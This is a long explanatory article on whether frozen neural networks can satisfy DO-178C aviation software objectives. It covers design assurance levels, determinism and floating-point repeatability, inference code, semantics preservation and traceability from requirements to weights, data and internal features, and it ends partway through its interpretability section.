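# Can a trained neural network satisfy the assurance objectives written for conventional aviation software?

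## Airborne software assurance and trained networks

Airborne software assurance is the work of showing an aviation authority that an aircraft's software is fit for its purpose before the aircraft enters service. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both accept the same software standard, which the American body RTCA publishes as DO-178C and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. The standard serves as a means of compliance, which is a method that an authority accepts for showing that a design meets a rule. The core of DO-178C is a list of objectives, which are items the developer has to show, such as "test coverage of low-level requirements is achieved". Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*,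 an applicant who uses the standard should satisfy every objective for the software's level.

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, is older than the present generation of machine learning. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study that reconstructs the standard's underlying argument, dates the first edition to 1982, a complete rewrite to 1992 and the current edition to 2011, when a committee updated the 1992 text rather than rewriting it. All three editions suit programs that people write line by line. A neural network's behaviour instead depends on internal numbers that an algorithm sets by working through examples. Such networks are attractive for jobs that are hard to program by hand. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) mentions spotting debris on a runway, reading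 airport signs, avoiding collisions and diagnosing faults. A network that does any of this on board must be approved like other software, and it is far from obvious that it can be.

### From hazard to assurance level

How much a developer has to show depends on how much harm the software could do, which engineers determine before they design the software. The guideline for this stage is ARP4754B, from the standards body SAE International (ED-79B in Europe). Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems have to do, ask how each function could go wrong, and judge the effect on the aircraft and the people in it. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, notes that a function that works incorrectly or does something unintended is often more dangerous than one that is lost. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on the safety rule for large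 airplanes, gives the example of a system that predicts windshear. Its software may be complex, but its failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and no prediction.

The severity of the effect determines the design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E. Engineers then allocate that level to the hardware and software that carry out the function, according to a summary of the ARP4754B process by LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools. The table below lists the FAA's severity classes and probability targets with the number of DO-178C objectives at each level. The objective counts come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

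| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | Level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
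| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra crew workload | about 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E | 0 |

The match between effect and level is looser for other aircraft. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system that could lead to loss of control.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. The FAA recounts that in the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes. Checking every hazard against one total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and gave each an equal share. Rushby derives the same number from the life of a fleet.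 A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic conditions each, and none of the hundred is to occur in the life of the fleet, each condition must have a rate near 10⁻⁹ per hour. Meeting this rate is not enough, because the rule also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe.

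### Why software has a level and no failure rate

These targets do not apply directly to the code, and level A software has no demonstrated failure rate of 10⁻⁹. A manufacturer with enough pumps or relays in service can measure how often they wear out. Software does not wear out. It fails because of a design error that was present from the start and takes effect whenever a particular input triggers it. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such errors. The FAA distinguishes errors from failures for the same reason. It treats an error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, which may cause a failure but does not count as one.

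Engineers can test a simple device exhaustively, but the FAA considers this impossible for a complex system when nobody can determine all its states, and impractical when it would take too many tests. In place of exhaustive testing, developers use development assurance, a set of planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that they have found and corrected their errors. DO-178C applies development assurance to software. Higher software levels require more of these actions and require someone other than the author to perform more of them.

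Why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures is less clear than it looks, and Rushby calls it a conundrum. The answer Rushby favours, which builds on work by Littlewood and others, concerns the chance that software is perfect, in the sense that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. On that view

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the probability of imperfection to 1, and demand random testing until the probability that imperfect software fails is typically below 10⁻³. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second probability to 1, and rely on the DO-178C objectives to reduce the first. Rushby doubts that the objectives bring it anywhere near 10⁻⁹. Judging by the incidents on record in 2011, the failure rate of recent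 aircraft software might be 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Since whole systems also undergo massive testing, level A might reduce the probability of imperfection only to about 10⁻⁴.

The formula is awkward to apply to a trained network. A network that misreads one image in a thousand is certainly imperfect, unless its requirements allow that error rate. Its developer can hardly argue that it is probably perfect, and has to address the second factor instead.

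### The chain from requirement to test

DO-178C follows a chain of descriptions, each more detailed than the one above. In a fuel system, for example, the system requirement might be that the fuel in the two wings stays balanced. A high-level requirement might then be that the software opens the transfer valve if one wing tank holds 200 kg more than the other for ten seconds (the numbers are invented). The low-level requirements are the detailed design, which names the variables, the comparison and the timer so that a programmer can write the source code without further information. A compiler turns the source code into the executable code that runs on the aircraft. Testers work from the requirements, not the code, so they try an imbalance of 199 kg, one of 201 kg, and a sensor that has stopped responding.

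Developers record the links along this chain in both directions, a practice called traceability. Every requirement must lead to code and tests, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement. According to Zietsman's *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), code with no requirement counts as a certification finding even if it works correctly. The concern is unintended behaviour, which is anything the software does that no requirement asked for. Developers also check for it by measuring structural coverage, or how much of the code's structure the requirements-based tests have exercised. Patmos' *ARP 4754A Introduction*, which covers the previous edition of the system guideline, explains that when a new requirement emerges during design, developers must send it back to the safety engineers, who check it for new hazards.

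All this establishes that the software correctly implements its requirements, which is not enough to show that it is safe. Holloway and Graydon show that DO-178C supports a conclusion about safety only because a separate process has already supplied requirements that include everything needed for safety. A developer who follows the standard will correctly implement even bad requirements. Requirements have been the weak point in practice. Rushby concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all flight software failures came from improper requirements, and none from programming errors.

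The software level determines how much of the chain from requirements to code a developer has to show. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the case at level D rests on two main claims, that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements and that the executable code satisfies those high-level requirements, with normal and abnormal inputs, on the computer used in flight. Objectives on planning, version control and quality assurance support these claims, and the developer does not have to show the software's internal workings.

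Level C adds 36 objectives, many of which concern the software's internals. The developer has to produce low-level requirements and source code, verify both, test against the detailed design, and show that the tests execute every statement. Level B adds seven: three about compatibility with the target computer, three about whether requirements and code are verifiable, and one that requires the tests to exercise every outcome of each decision in the code. Level A adds two more, one of which requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the strictest structural measure. Level A also requires more independence, which the tool vendor Ansys defines as verification by someone who did not produce the item. Rapita Systems counts 33 objectives that require independence at level A and 5 at level D.

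The hardest step for a trained network is from Level D to Level C, well below the top of the scale, because Level C requires developers to produce and defend a detailed design.

### How a network is trained

A small example is enough to see the difficulty. Suppose a network estimates fuel flow from four inputs: weight, altitude, speed and air temperature. It consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple fixed function, which often just replaces negative values by zero:

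output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b)

The network has two layers of 20 units and one output unit, which gives it (4 × 20 + 20) + (20 × 20 + 20) + (20 + 1) = 541 weights and biases. Networks that process camera images have far more.

An engineer chooses this layout. Nobody chooses the 541 numbers, most of which start out random. The training program feeds in an example with a known answer, perhaps from flight records, and measures the error, for instance as the square of the difference. It then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight slightly in the better direction:

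new w = old w − η × (slope of the error with respect to w)

Here η is a small step size. The program repeats this many times over thousands of examples, until the error hardly falls. The engineers then test the network on examples that they held back. Generalisation is good performance on inputs that belong to the intended conditions but were not used in training. On the aircraft, a conventional program called the inference code reads the finished weights and does the multiplications and additions.

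In one sense the network does have a detailed design. Its layout and 541 numbers are all that a programmer needs to implement it, which is why Dmitriev and colleagues propose to treat the trained model itself as low-level requirements. But no engineer derived those numbers from the requirement above. In conventional work, a designer derives each level from the one before it and explains why it is sufficient. The FAA describes these links as broken for a trained network. Weight number 217, for example, contributes a little to many different outputs and does not stand for high altitude or any clause of a requirement. A second training run from another random start could give it a very different value with equally good results.

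Engineers choose a network's data, layout, error measure and stopping point. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intent behind a network emerges from its training and not from "shall" statements. One practical reason is that networks are needed largely for tasks that are hard to specify in such statements. For example, no one can write down, pixel by pixel, what makes a dark patch on a runway a piece of debris.

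### Frozen and adaptive components

A learned component is any part of a system whose behaviour came from training on data. After training, its developers can freeze the weights, so that they are the same on every flight, or let them keep changing in service. The FAA calls the first case "learned" AI and the second "learning" AI, and wants separate assurance methods for them.

The developer of a frozen component can complete assurance before it enters service, as with ordinary software. A company may collect data in flight and retrain the network on the ground, but each new version has to go through assurance again, which limits how often the company can update it. A component that keeps learning has no fixed version to approve, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA warns that such a system could learn something inaccurate and lose its initial safety. New rules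 may be necessary, perhaps with active monitoring or recurrent certification.

NASA tested an adaptive network in flight on a modified F-15, where it adapted to a simulated failure of a tail surface. In civil aviation, however, the current certification question is about frozen networks. Dmitriev and colleagues leave adaptive systems out of their analysis, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks that learn offline from labelled examples.

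### Three questions for each objective

A frozen network is a fixed computation, and its developer can check it against DO-178C one objective at a time. The network can often meet an objective as worded. Version control, for example, is much the same task for a file of weights as for source code. At level D, where the objectives on detailed design do not apply, Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network can meet every remaining objective. However, a network sometimes satisfies an objective trivially, and the authority may then learn very little from the result.

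When a network cannot meet an objective as worded, or meets it only trivially, the developer may be able to serve the objective's purpose another way. Rushby points out that the previous edition, DO-178B, already allowed this if the alternative satisfied the objective's "intent". But hardly anyone wrote the intents down, and Rushby finds three possible purposes behind MC/DC alone. Holloway and Graydon had the same problem when they looked for the reasoning behind the standard. Committee members had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but had disagreed, at times intensely, about why. So anyone who offers a substitute, whether a mathematical proof or the checks on data and training that EASA calls learning assurance, must first argue what the original objective was for.

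Designers might instead make the system safe without meeting the objective. The safety rule applies to the aircraft and its systems, and under the FAA's fail-safe principle designers should already assume that any single element will fail. They could accept that a network will sometimes be wrong and add a simple, fully verified monitor that can switch to a conventional fallback. Much of the safety argument would then depend on showing that the monitor recognises dangerous outputs in time and that the fallback can handle any situation in which it takes over.

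## Determinism and the code that runs the network

A common objection is that neural networks cannot meet DO-178C's objectives because they are non-deterministic. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, which sets out joint work with NASA, refers to the "evolving, non-deterministic nature of these algorithms" and adds that current practice relies on repeatable results, which many of them do not give. The FAA's later roadmap describes learned AI, whose weights no longer change, as "fixed and deterministic algorithms", but five pages later it refers to "the stochastic nature of AI". FAA slides (2024) repeat that learned AI creates deterministic algorithms.

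These statements conflict less than they seem to, because people use "deterministic" for three different properties: the same input always gives the same output, execution time has a known upper limit, and someone specified the program's behaviour before it was built. A frozen network can have the first two properties, but nobody specified its behaviour in advance.

A trained neural network can give the same output every time it receives the same input. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) points out that a model is a function determined by its weights if it does not learn in service and runs on deterministic code. Training involves chance, but it ends before the aircraft takes off. The developers can compute the output for any input they choose, but they lack an independent statement of what that output should be.

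The trade publication The Air Current distinguishes these meanings in its glossary, which notes that a frozen model on suitable hardware may be deterministic even though people often reserve the word for conventional software. Zietsman conflates them, taking determinism to mean repeatability but concluding that a trained network lacks it mainly because no requirement describes the weights. That is a good argument about specification, but it has no bearing on repeatability. Zietsman also mentions the random sampling that many language models use to choose words, but a network that estimates fuel flow has no such step.

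Repeatability is a limited assurance because it concerns only identical inputs, and a camera on an aircraft hardly ever records the same image twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a network responds consistently to similar inputs, but *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* warns that outputs can change suddenly between nearly identical images. Such a network might look random to a pilot, although it would give exactly the same outputs if someone replayed the recording.

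### What can break repeatability

Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because −100,000,000 + 1 rounds to −100,000,000.

A network adds up long lists of products, and parallel hardware splits each list among many units. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes two ways of combining the partial sums on a graphics processor. Either the software fixes the order, or each unit adds its share to a running total in an order that can change from run to run. Even a fixed order can change with a new software library or with the number of inputs the processor handles together. *God Does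 Not Play Dice* (2026) traces the effect of the number of inputs in software that serves language models to many users at once.

Moving a network to different hardware can also change its results. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a single graphics processor typically repeats its own results exactly, but two generations of processor are not guaranteed to add numbers in the same order. Recent NVIDIA processors also typically round the inputs to nominally 32-bit matrix multiplications to a shorter format unless engineers switch this off, so the trained model that serves as the reference may be less precise than its developers believe.

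Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, measured such effects on Raspberry Pi computers, which use the kind of small processor common in embedded devices. They ran 1,000 images through one image classifier on one processor and changed only the software library that did the arithmetic. All 1,000 outputs changed, although on average the two versions agreed in the first 15 of 23 binary digits, and the predicted label was the same every time. The unchanged labels are somewhat reassuring for a classifier, but the paper also cites earlier work in which researchers constructed borderline images that received different labels on different processors.

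Quantising the network, that is, converting its numbers to 8-bit integers, removed the differences. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the available bits, so the order of addition no longer matters. Some desktop and server processors cap intermediate totals, however, and on those the order can still affect the result. Quantisation makes the network more repeatable but also turns it into a slightly different function from the one the engineers trained.

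In one of their failed runs, the software accepted a request for one arithmetic library but silently used another, so a test meant to compare two libraries compared one with itself. Avionics developers can remove all these sources of variation by fixing the order of operations, the software and the processor, but this failure shows that they also have to know what is actually running.

### Inference code as ordinary software

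Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA have worked through what this involves for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. No onboard sensor measures that weight, so operators add up the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload, which gives a very cautious figure. A better estimate would help with terrain warnings and with deciding when to replace parts. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates the weight at takeoff from 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power. The network receives 25 readings of each parameter, taken twice a second, and returns one number.

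The recurrent network processes the readings in order and carries a memory from each step to the next. This memory could make the output depend on earlier flights, so the program resets it before every estimate. The same 350 readings therefore always give the same weight.

They assume that the estimator is level C software, which means that the developer has to produce low-level requirements. They accept that the high-level requirements cannot specify an expected output for a given input, because no formula connects the flight parameters to the weight. They therefore make the high-level requirements statistical. The mean error must stay below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight, and the network must account for more than 80% of the variation in weight.

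Once the network is trained, the remaining work resembles conventional software development. The developers specify the network's layers and calculations, model them in a formal design tool called Scade, and generate C code with a tool qualified for avionics use. The Scade model and the weight values serve as low-level requirements. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes another route, a program that translates a network's description into plain C, layer by layer, with all memory set aside in advance. The resulting code is mostly loops of multiplications and additions, which tests can cover easily.

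Valot and colleagues keep the weights out of the code. DO-178C calls this kind of data a parameter data item, meaning data that influences what the software does without changing the executable code. Airbus could then retrain the network and load a new weight file without redoing the documents for the code. For this to be safe, the code has to work with any file it might receive, so the developers limit how large the weights may be and use a mathematical bounding method to check that no intermediate result can overflow. They also replace some of the network's smooth functions with simple cut-offs at 0 and 1, which are faster and keep the numbers in range. Because this changes what the network computes, it may need further training.

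All this makes the executable code traceable at every step to the description of the trained model, but that description still cannot be traced to the higher-level requirements.

### Execution time

An aircraft computer shares its time among many tasks, so developers need to know the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on its processor. Networks are well suited to this analysis because a network of fixed layout does practically the same arithmetic for every input, whereas many conventional programs loop until some condition holds. In the weight estimator, all loops have fixed limits and the few branches take equal time, so Valot and colleagues find nothing in the network's own code that would make its execution time vary.

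The hardware makes timing less regular. The estimator has to finish within one millisecond, and its developers timed it on two avionics processors, running at 900 and 300 MHz. They concluded that time was not a problem, but their measurements do not establish the worst-case execution time. A full analysis, which they left for later, would add margins for memory caches and interference between processor cores.

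Aït-Aïssa and colleagues calculated bounds on execution time for a larger image-processing network based on GoogLeNet. An analysis tool put the worst case at 29 billion cycles on one core, or 29 seconds at 1 GHz. Four cores reduced this by only 8%, because two early layers account for more than four fifths of the total and did not run in parallel. The tool did not support the processor they used, so they analysed the code for a different one and could not compare the bounds with their measurements. The measurements also showed why engineers worry about multiple cores, as the cores interfered heavily with one another while reading the input and one later layer took far longer than usual in one run out of ten.

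Floating-point arithmetic also complicates timing analysis. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes a network that steers a small car and must respond every 100 milliseconds. With floating-point calculations, the timing analysis became too inaccurate to guarantee this. Engineers can use integers instead, or design their own circuit on a configurable chip. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) recommends the configurable chip because the whole design can be inspected. A time limit may therefore restrict the network's size or the choice of processor, but it does not rule out neural networks.

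### Semantics preservation

Engineers train and test a network on powerful computers, using software that could not be used on an aircraft. The test results apply to the aircraft only if the onboard network behaves like the one tested. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) calls this property semantics preservation and identifies it as the main aim of the draft aviation standard ARP6983 for the implementation stage. Ordinary deployment tools are poorly suited to this aim because they were designed for convenience and speed. EASA also wants developers to show that converting the model does not degrade its behaviour.

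How close is close enough? Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, answer that the deployed model must still pass every test that the trained model passed. Suppose the requirement limits the largest error to R. Call the true value f, the trained model's output f₁ and the deployed model's output f₂. Then

max |f − f₂| ≤ max |f − f₁| + max |f₁ − f₂|.

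The deployed model is sure to pass if the last term is no larger than R minus the trained model's error. In an earlier version of the weight estimator, R was 1.0 and the trained model's largest error was 0.55, which left a margin of just under 0.45. The requirement on explained variation was much tighter, because the model scored 0.841 against a minimum of 0.83. That requirement left a margin of 0.008, which became the limit for the whole model.

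They also distinguish four levels of detail at which two versions of a network can agree. At the first level, the versions share only the mathematical formula. The second adds the number format, the third the order of every operation, and the fourth the way the processor carries the operations out. The fourth level matters because some processors hold intermediate results at higher precision than memory does, so a compiler that moves such a result to memory forces an extra rounding.

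The table shows the largest difference between the trained and deployed estimator over 4,288 test samples. The first row is for an embedded avionics processor, and the other rows are for an ordinary server.

| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point (embedded) | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | yes |
| 16-bit integer | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | yes |
| 14-bit integer | 2 × 10⁻³ | yes |
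| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 3 × 10⁻³ | yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 2 × 10⁻² | no |
| 12-bit integer | 2 × 10⁻² | no |
| 10-bit integer | 3 × 10⁻² | no |

On the embedded processor, the difference was less than one ten-thousandth of the limit. Coarse number formats were a much greater danger than changing machines.

In 2025 the team considered an exact match too hard a constraint. For the newer estimator they require a bit-for-bit match with the trained model, which lets them carry over the accuracy results from the training computer without calculating margins. Of nine builds with different processors, compilers and number formats, eight matched the trained model exactly on the test data. The ninth failed because its compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single instructions, which round once instead of twice. A stricter setting on the same compiler fixed the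 mismatch.

This is strong evidence but not a proof, because the 2,110 test samples could miss a discrepancy that appears only for rare inputs. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and suggests that later work might prove the limit for all inputs, or at least bound the probability of exceeding it.

A proof would still not show that the weights are right. On the test data, the new estimator's mean error is 1.9% of the maximum takeoff weight, or 190 kg for a ten-tonne helicopter, and every exact copy makes the same errors. In the earlier version, the trained network's largest error was nearly 800,000 times the largest difference introduced by deployment. At startup, the estimator's software verifies a checksum to detect damage to the weight file. Weights learned from bad data would pass this check, and correct inference code would then use them exactly as stored.

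## Traceability from requirements to weights

An exact copy of the helicopter weight estimator contains every number that training produced, but no record of why any of them has its value. In conventional software, traceability supplies that record. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the usual method, in which an engineer writes a requirement's identifier in a comment above the function that implements it. The comment makes someone state why the function exists, though it does not prove that the function is right. Traceability works only if engineers check the links between requirements and code in both directions.

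### Two faults that traces catch

Take the invented fuel system again. H1 is its earlier requirement, to open the transfer valve after ten seconds of an imbalance above 200 kg, and H2 is a new one, to close the valve once the tanks are level. A programmer writes these lines, which run once a second:

```c
if (sensor_ok) diff = left - right;            /* L1: derived    */
if (abs(diff) > 200) timer++; else timer = 0;  /* L2: from H1    */
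if (timer > 10) open_valve();                  /* L2: from H1    */
if (altitude < 500) open_valve();              /* no requirement */
```

No line of code traces to H2, so the programmer has forgotten a requirement. The last line is extraneous code, which means code or data that traces to no requirement. Perhaps it is left over from a ground test. Tests based on the requirements could easily miss it, since a tester checking H1 has no reason to vary the altitude, but it would unintentionally open a valve on every landing.

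The first line also has no parent among the high-level requirements, but for a legitimate reason. H1 does not mention failed sensors, so the designer decided to keep the last good reading when one fails. A requirement that comes from a design decision like this, and not from a higher-level requirement, is called a derived requirement. Like any requirement that emerges during design, it has to go back to the safety engineers because, as AFuzion's *DO-178C Software Requirements for Avionics Engineers and Managers* explains, it may have no parent. A safety engineer might well object to this one, because if the sensor failed while it showed an imbalance of 250 kg, the software would keep opening the valve long after the tanks were level.

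The derived requirement and the extraneous line of code both add behaviour that is not in the high-level requirements, but someone documented the derived requirement and gave others a chance to reject it.

### The argument that networks break the chain

Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a trained model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives, and Zietsman argues the same. The argument has four steps:

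1. Every element of the code must trace to a requirement.
2. In a network, the weights are the elements that determine behaviour.
3. No single weight implements a requirement.
4. The trace therefore stops at the model as a whole.

The opening premise is stricter than ordinary practice, in which engineers trace requirements to functions and blocks of code, not to every constant. In a conventional program, one requirement could cover a table of air density at thousands of altitudes, because a reviewer can check any entry against a published model of the atmosphere. Weights have no comparable independent source for their values, and this is a bigger obstacle than their large number.

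The weights determine the network's behaviour, since the inference code runs the same loops whatever their values. Being data does not exempt them from the traceability rule, because DO-178B's definition of dead code, quoted in a draft by the standards group ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23 (2010), covers "code (or data)" that traces to no requirement.

DO-178C has separate rules for parameter data items, the category in which Valot and colleagues place the estimator's weights. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), high-level requirements must describe the structure and attributes of such data and, where applicable, its values. Dmitriev and colleagues reject treating weights this way because a developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which they consider practical for a small configuration table but impossible for a large network.

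The estimator's requirements show how little this category captures. The weight file must have the right dimensions, and the overall size of each group of weights must be smaller than it was before training. Valot and colleagues chose this limit because training usually keeps weights near their starting size. But the random starting weights, shrunk by one per cent, would also meet both requirements. Only the accuracy tests distinguish a trained file from a useless one, and they apply to the model as a whole.

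No single weight in a neural network implements a requirement, just as no single character of a conventional program does. A requirement might still be traceable to something smaller than the whole model, such as a group of weights or a pattern in the numbers they produce. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks contain such parts and whether people can identify them reliably.

### When examples define the requirement

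The weight estimator has a clear target, because engineers can weigh a helicopter and compare the result with the estimate. Recognising a runway sign is harder to specify. A taxiing aircraft has to notice, for example, the sign that marks a holding position, which it must not cross without the controller's approval. Engineers can easily write that the system shall detect and classify airport signs, but, as with runway debris, they cannot define a sign pixel by pixel.

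Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, argues that engineers using AI typically can't state the correct output for every input. If they could, they could probably build the function without AI. Aravantinos and Diehl similarly argue that the design lacks low-level requirements because developers use networks for tasks that people have failed to divide into explicit steps.

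For signs, the trace is therefore already weak at the high-level requirement, where the meaning of "sign" depends on labelled images. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) describes the knowledge in such data as an implicit specification. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built a system of this kind and treated the datasets as high-level requirements.

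This creates two versions of the requirement, one in words and one in images, and Adelard expects them to disagree in places. Suppose the people who labelled the images skipped every sign half covered in snow. A network that ignored such signs would violate the written requirement but match the data, so a reviewer who traced its behaviour only as far as the data would approve the error.

### The trained model as its own design

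One reply is to accept the trained model as the low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues borrow this idea from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for projects in which engineers design the software as an executable model and write the code from it. The draft standard ED-324 contains a similar idea. According to Valot and colleagues, it calls for an unambiguous description of the model, so that implementers start from a complete specification.

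As in the weight estimator, this restores the lower part of the chain, so reviewers can find operations the programmers forgot and code the description does not require.

Much less can be traced between the model and the high-level requirements above it. For the sign classifier, Dmitriev and colleagues test the networks to show that they comply with those requirements. Tests can expose a forgotten requirement if the test images exercise it. But extraneous behaviour can't be detected, because once the network is the requirement, everything it does counts as required. In the fuel example, the programmer could make the stray altitude line count as required in the same way, by copying it into the design document.

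The comparison with DO-331 is weakest on traceability. When engineers draw a control law as a block diagram, they can explain why they included each block, but nobody can explain the purpose of each weight in a trained network.

Strictly, a behaviour that training adds should count as a derived requirement and go to the safety engineers. Developers can do this for rules they choose themselves. For the weight estimator, Valot and colleagues add a derived requirement that the software must mark its output invalid when the flight parameters leave the operational design domain (ODD), the declared range of conditions it is meant to work in. The ODD may be narrower than the sensors allow, because some regions have too little data or the model performs badly there. The rule consists of simple limits, such as one parameter below a threshold and another above one, which a safety engineer can read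 and challenge.

Dmitriev and colleagues consider the task "practically infeasible" for rules that a network has learned from its examples. They justify not meeting the objective by adding a second, dissimilar network and a monitor that compares the two. This may limit the harm from an unknown behaviour, but it does not identify the behaviour.

### Tracing requirements to data

If the training examples define the network's behaviour, perhaps requirements should be traced to those examples. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) raised the question of whether a requirement that a car stop for pedestrians should be linked to parts of the network or to a million images of people crossing the road.

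Aravantinos and Diehl replace the low-level requirements with everything the training software needs to produce the network: the training data, the network's layout and a "learning configuration". This configuration includes the error measure, the random seeds and the versions of the software and hardware.

Linking each training image directly to a requirement achieves little. If a function has to work in towns, all its training images will show towns, and the link will give no reason for including any particular one. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore propose an intermediate document, the domain coverage model, which divides the intended conditions into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image is linked to one part. A part with too many images is probably too broad to reveal gaps, and one with too few is probably too narrow to cover.

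The sign classifier puts much of this into practice. Its data requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. Dmitriev and colleagues tagged their simulated images with these conditions, and a tool called DataTrace linked the tags to the written requirements. The resulting table lists 228 images in fair weather, 108 in rain, 96 in fog and 48 in snow.

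A reviewer can see from these counts that snow has few images. The weather counts add up to only 480, whereas 552 images have a distance tag, so at least 72 images have no weather tag. But the table counts each condition separately, and the conditions can combine in 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 ways. That is more than twice the number of images, so most combinations have no example.

Data links can therefore expose images that serve no requirement and forgotten requirements, such as a kind of weather for which nobody collected images. They cannot show what the network learned. Cheng and colleagues showed this directly with networks that suggest lane changes on a motorway. They first checked that the training data contained no examples of the dangerous behaviour, moving left quickly when another vehicle was on the left. They then trained networks of several sizes on the same data and calculated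 the highest leftward speed that each could suggest in that situation. One network never exceeded about 0.5 metres per second, while another could reach 2.1, even though the links from requirements to data would have been identical for both.

The learning configuration and the network's layout need a different kind of trace, because engineers mostly arrive at them by trial and error. Often the only reason they can give for using 50 layers instead of 40 is that 50 worked better. Aravantinos and Diehl suggest recording this by linking each version to the data and settings that produced it, to the previous version, and to a score that shows an improvement.

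Such a history is useful when someone later discovers faulty data and has to find every model that was trained on it. They admit that it is also easy to falsify, since a developer can hide the failed attempts and present the last version as the first. They consider making developers start from an approved simple network and add one layer at a time, but concede that this may be too restrictive. A more basic problem is that the score covers only what someone thought to measure, so a new version can score higher and acquire an unwanted behaviour in the same training run.

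### Tracing requirements to internal features

Finding unwanted behaviour requires a way to look inside the network. In 2017 Cheng and colleagues proposed replacing the links between requirements and code with links between neurons and features. Developers would state the conditions that activate each neuron. Cheng and colleagues managed this only partially in their own motorway study. A year later Aravantinos and Diehl, from the same German institute, rejected links to individual neurons or weights because nobody could interpret what one neuron does.

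Later research on interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, suggests that a concept such as the edge of a runway may correspond to a particular combination of values across many neurons rather than to a single neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to produce evidence for certification. The network it studies locates four points on a runway in a camera image, typically the corners, and other software can use these points to calculate the aircraft's position.

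The network divides the image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A small final stage, with only about 1,500 weights, uses these descriptions to decide how much each patch should count towards the position of each corner. Because this stage is so simple, nearly all the work of recognising the runway must already be present in the 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues approximate each description z as a sum of standard patterns, which they call atoms:

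z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

Each d is an atom, and each x measures how strongly that atom is present. An algorithm finds the 512 atoms that best reproduce the descriptions when at most eight may be present in any patch. Weighted sums of these atoms account for more than 90% of the variation in descriptions that were not used to find the atoms.

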